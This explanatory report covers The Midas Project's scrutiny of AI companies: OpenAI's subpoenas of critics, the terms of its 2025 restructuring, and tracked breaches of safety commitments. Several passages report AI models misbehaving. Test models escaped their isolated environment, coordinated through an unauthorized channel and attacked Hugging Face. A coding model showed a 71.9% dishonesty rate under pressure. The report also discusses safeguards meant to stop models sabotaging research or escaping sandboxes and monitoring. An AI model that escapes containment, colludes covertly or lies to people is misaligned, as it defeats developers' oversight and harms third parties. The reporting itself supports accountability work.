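No outcome of the complaint is public. Section 6103 of the tax code forbids the IRS from disclosing information about a particular taxpayer's returns, including whether it has opened an examination. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group suing for IRS records on another subject, said in its lawsuit that it was not asking for such information. According to MuckRock's *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, a person who requested records of OpenAI's lobbying was refused under the same section and objected that charities' lobbying figures are public anyway.

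The IRS publishes the names of charities whose exemption it revokes, so the public would find out if OpenAI lost its exemption. The public probably wouldn't find out if the IRS had audited the nonprofit, settled with it or discarded the complaint. The lack of news since July 2025 is therefore not evidence for either side.

### The open letter

The Midas Project and other nonprofits then organized "An Open Letter to OpenAI", which asked the company seven questions about the restructuring. The signatories asked whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, whether the nonprofit would keep full control, which directors would receive equity, whether the profit caps would survive and whether OpenAI planned to sell AGI commercially. They also asked OpenAI to recommit to its Charter and to publish its for-profit company's operating agreement, along with any estimate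 of the profits above the cap.

More than 10,000 people signed the letter, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Most of its questions needed only a yes or no, and an answer to the one about directors' equity would have cleared up much of the tax complaint. Johnston later wrote that OpenAI, which boasted of its "listening sessions" with civil society, had responded to the letter with legal demands.

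### The subpoenas

On the evening of August 19, 2025, while Johnston was traveling in California, his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations, which OpenAI had hired to deliver two 15-page subpoenas, one for The Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. Both eventually reached him by email.

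A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which OpenAI wanted here for its defense against Musk's lawsuit. In a US federal case, a party's lawyers can send one to someone outside the case without asking a judge. The recipient can object in writing, and the lawyers must then negotiate or ask the court to enforce it.

OpenAI asked about any ties to Musk or Meta. It also asked for the name of everyone who had funded The Midas Project, with dates and amounts, and for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, its structure and any possible change to that structure. The group had spent most of the year on that subject, so the request covered nearly all of its records. Johnston wrote that OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

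Some of that was sensitive. "The OpenAI Files" cites public material, but Field reported that the group had also spoken confidentially with former employees and others close to the company. The group also had private information about people who signed the open letter.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits: Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Whitmer's group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Encode, a three-person policy group, received nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. One covered all its documents on SB 53, the California AI safety bill it was then supporting, and another covered any coordination with Musk over the open letter. OpenAI asked Whitmer's group about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

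The Midas Project's partner, the Tech Oversight Project, had not reported a subpoena by October.

### OpenAI's reasons and Johnston's denial

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics. Earlier in 2025 he had offered $97.4 billion for the company, and OpenAI (2025) called this a "fake takeover bid" in its counterclaims against him. It also sought documents from Meta about possible coordination with Musk. According to Fortune (2025), Meta objected that it had never joined the bid.

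Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X in October. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations had campaigned for Musk's position, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said the demand for "all" documents was standard wording that lawyers on both sides would then narrow.

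Johnston denied any connection. He said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, and that OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax filing, which showed it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. He told Field that if Musk were funding the group, he would have to be giving very little.

Kwon's argument fits some of the recipients better than others. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, and the Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015. The Midas Project had not taken part in the lawsuit. It was indeed young, but it had spent its first months campaigning against Cognition, well before OpenAI announced its restructuring. Its opposition to the restructuring is weak evidence that it was working for Musk, especially since charities, labor leaders and former OpenAI employees opposed the plan too.

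Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had a better argument. According to The Decoder, she said the main goal was to learn who had funded the groups and whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". That concern applies to The Midas Project, at least on a small scale. Jaan Tallinn, whose money was behind its largest institutional grant, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. The groups said Anthropic itself had given them nothing, which could still be true, but readers of "The OpenAI Files" might reasonably want to know about Tallinn's connection to both. That connection would have justified a question about funders, but OpenAI had asked for far more.

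James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant to the case. He said small organizations would run up large legal bills whether they complied or fought, and suggested OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

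### What the court decided

No ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas is known, but the magistrate judge handling the evidence became impatient with OpenAI's wider search. The judge had let the company look into Musk's bid, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 the judge blocked further requests about the bid and any role Meta had in it.

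That decision weakened the theory behind the subpoenas but did not cancel them. Encode objected in writing, and Calvin, its general counsel, said OpenAI never replied. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not. Kwon said that month that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI could have asked the court to order the documents' release if it had thought them essential.

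OpenAI resisted sharing its own records in Musk's lawsuit. In September the court ordered it to give Musk key planning documents about the restructuring, rejecting its argument that the documents could influence future takeover bids (Law360, *Musk v. Altman et al*). OpenAI later won the case because Musk had sued too late (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions*, 2026).

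For Johnston, the subpoenas had consequences even without a court order. He said that when he tried to buy legal insurance afterward, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, calling this another way of constraining speech. The evidence is his own account, and he did not name the insurers. A group that publishes accusations against large companies needs such insurance more than most, and can't easily pay a lawyer without it.

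Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to allow it. Her organization had received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

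## The terms of the conversion and the record of changed safety promises, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new PBC, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These stakes are ordinary shares, so the profit caps are gone. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

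How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how large OpenAI becomes. If the old caps had let investors and employees take out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received none of the first $1 trillion of profit and all of the rest. It now gets about 26% from the start. The two arrangements pay it the same amount if total profit is about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new one.

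### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta set out his conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings hers in a statement of no objection. Together they obtained 20 concessions. The most important requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least one more director had to sit only on that board within a year.

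The Midas Project had made its demands in "The OpenAI Files" and the open letter. The October terms met some of them.

| What The Midas Project wanted | What the October terms provide |
|---|---|
| Keep the profit caps | No caps; the nonprofit holds shares and a warrant |
| Keep a legal duty to put the mission first | Yes for safety and security; on other matters directors balance it against shareholders' interests |
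| Keep the nonprofit in full control | It appoints PBC directors, can remove them, and must approve a change of mission or a sale of major assets |
| Strong outside oversight | Regular meetings with the attorneys general, 21 days' notice of major changes and a public report every year |
| Recommit to the Charter | The PBC must adopt and publish it |
| Vet leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest | Conflict of interest policies and committees of independent directors, but no new review of Altman |

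The open letter had also asked whether OpenAI planned to sell AGI. Microsoft's license under its new agreement with OpenAI covers models built after AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the organizers of the April letter, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit had tried to do so once, when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned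 five days later.

### Compliance after eleven months

Kolter gave some evidence against Weissman's view when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did not explain what had worried the committee.

Not For Private Gain (2026) cited this testimony in September, when it checked 20 commitments against the public record. It rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant, three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due. The reviewers came from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, both of which OpenAI had subpoenaed, so they had little reason to be generous, but they found no commitment that OpenAI had plainly broken. "Presumed compliant" mostly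 means that nobody outside OpenAI can check. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval.

The nonprofit may have lacked the independence and resources to oversee the business. It had no chief executive and no known staff for that work. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business and ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. The second nonprofit-only director and the first annual report were due in late October 2026.

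The reviewers' most serious doubt was about the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They took a week to realize their own models were behind the attack.

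The company clearly handled this badly, but that doesn't prove anyone put profit ahead of the mission, since people who care only about safety can also misread a warning. A record of what the safety committee knew and when would help settle the question, and the reviewers asked OpenAI to include one in its annual report.

OpenAI also changed how it described its mission to the tax authorities. Its return for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024, filed in late 2025, omitted the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

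The new text matches the purpose already in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, so the charity's legal purpose did not change, although critics emphasized the missing word. The October terms also give safety more legal protection than a sentence on a tax return could. The edit is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to describe itself than of a change in its legal purpose. Part of The Midas Project's work is noticing such edits, and by then it had two public tools for recording them.

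### Grading the Seoul commitments

The older of these, the Seoul Tracker, covers the promises that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to assess its models for severe risks, define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The companies had until February 2025 to publish their plans.

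The Midas Project (2025) graded sixteen companies on five key components of the pledge and announced that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Even companies that had published a full plan, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, had defined their risk thresholds vaguely. The group credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

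Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as one opinionated view. That is sensible advice, because the difference between a B- and a C is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a company has published a plan. Companies were slow to publish plans. Four more companies joined the pledge, but only twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of the year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

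### Watchtower's cases

The group uses its other tool, Watchtower, to log changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, since a published plan is of little use if the company ignores or quietly rewrites it. The group explains the main cases in its newsletter, Model Republic. In 2026 it also tracked the AI industry's political spending.

The clearest case concerns xAI, Musk's company. In a framework published on August 20, 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK (xAI, 2025). The test treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its apparent beliefs, and counts how often its answers under pressure to lie contradict them.

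Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any question without clear harmful intent. The company released the model anyway, reasoning that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

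But xAI had not exempted coding models from the limit. In the same document, it acknowledged that people could use this one as a general chat model and said it ran the tests for that reason. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for Model Republic, Brittney Gallagher added that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding agents can. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online post, noted that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

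Google's case is less certain. It had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When The Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run more evaluations, which gave it no reason to hold the model back. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

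If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading. But if its second answer is true, Google kept its promise to evaluate the model, at least as Gallagher quotes that promise, and didn't tell the public what it found. The case therefore supports a complaint about openness better than a claim that Google skipped its tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that the company did not yet have. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to bind only Anthropic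 while competitors were "blazing ahead".

These are serious reasons, and a company that announces a change has not deceived anyone about its current policy, but it has still withdrawn a promise that people may have relied on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strict controls on AI and chose reviewers who largely share its concerns.

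### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies must follow their frameworks and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

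The Midas Project made its first accusation under the law within weeks. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, a rating it had given no model before. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), explained that the company was not sure the model was this capable but could not rule it out. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. On the most realistic one, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor.

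A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks associated with a High rating and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research or escaping its test environment.

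The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, violating both its own framework and SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

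The disputed words, "in conjunction with", appear in the risk column, where OpenAI warned that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy could get around sandboxing and monitoring. The safeguards column does not include long-range autonomy as a condition.

The requirement for a High rating is written as an unconditional rule, though OpenAI can fairly say that it meant each safeguard to match a risk, and that the only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, interpreted the rule as The Midas Project did, but with the qualifier "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, Mowshowitz, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also thought the text was clear.

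The two sides largely agreed about the safeguards. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. OpenAI therefore based its defense on the claim that the model lacked autonomy.

OpenAI also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that these methods could not rule out autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Johnston called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB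 53 lets companies write their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

Along with the model, OpenAI published mixed results from outside testers. A US government team saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, but Irregular, a security company, found that it could not solve any of a set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios.

OpenAI may well have been right about the model's limits, but it handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the rule.

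California's attorney general has not publicly resolved the matter. Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known. In September, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" a violation.

OpenAI's legal exposure changed in May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain found this document weaker than the Preparedness Framework and noted that it largely covers models released to the public. The Codex dispute was about use inside the company, so a similar complaint would now have much less legal basis. By September, OpenAI had still not revised the wording it had called ambiguous in February.

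The Hugging Face attack that summer shows that models can get out of OpenAI's test environments, which the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent. The attack did not involve GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not show that this model was dangerous. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

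### Does the log punish precise promises?

A log of broken promises can only include companies that have made promises. The Midas Project could show that xAI had exceeded its limit because xAI had published a number. If xAI had written only that it would "aim for a high standard of honesty", a score of 71.9% would not have violated its framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its framework vague.

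Companies do seem to reason this way when legal penalties are involved. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in May. Both companies probably acted more because of the law than out of fear of a small watchdog, but Watchtower adds to the same incentive.

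The Seoul Tracker partly corrects for this because it grades what companies promise as well as what they do. Anthropic, which had made the most detailed commitments, came first, and companies that published nothing did badly. But a grade from early 2025 gets less attention than a new accusation. All four companies in Gallagher's article had published fairly detailed frameworks. The article does not mention Mistral, which had fallen short of its Seoul pledge.

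Gallagher argues that companies should not write the standards themselves. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. If every developer had to set a limit on dishonesty, for example, no company could avoid scrutiny by omitting one. Dean Ball, a policy writer she cites for the opposing view, thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on good standards, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength.

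Ball's point is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but it doesn't require letting each company decide how specific its framework should be. A law could require every framework to include measurable limits and let technical experts set them. Until a law does this, Watchtower's entries are best read alongside the Seoul grades, because a company with no recorded violations may have promised very little.
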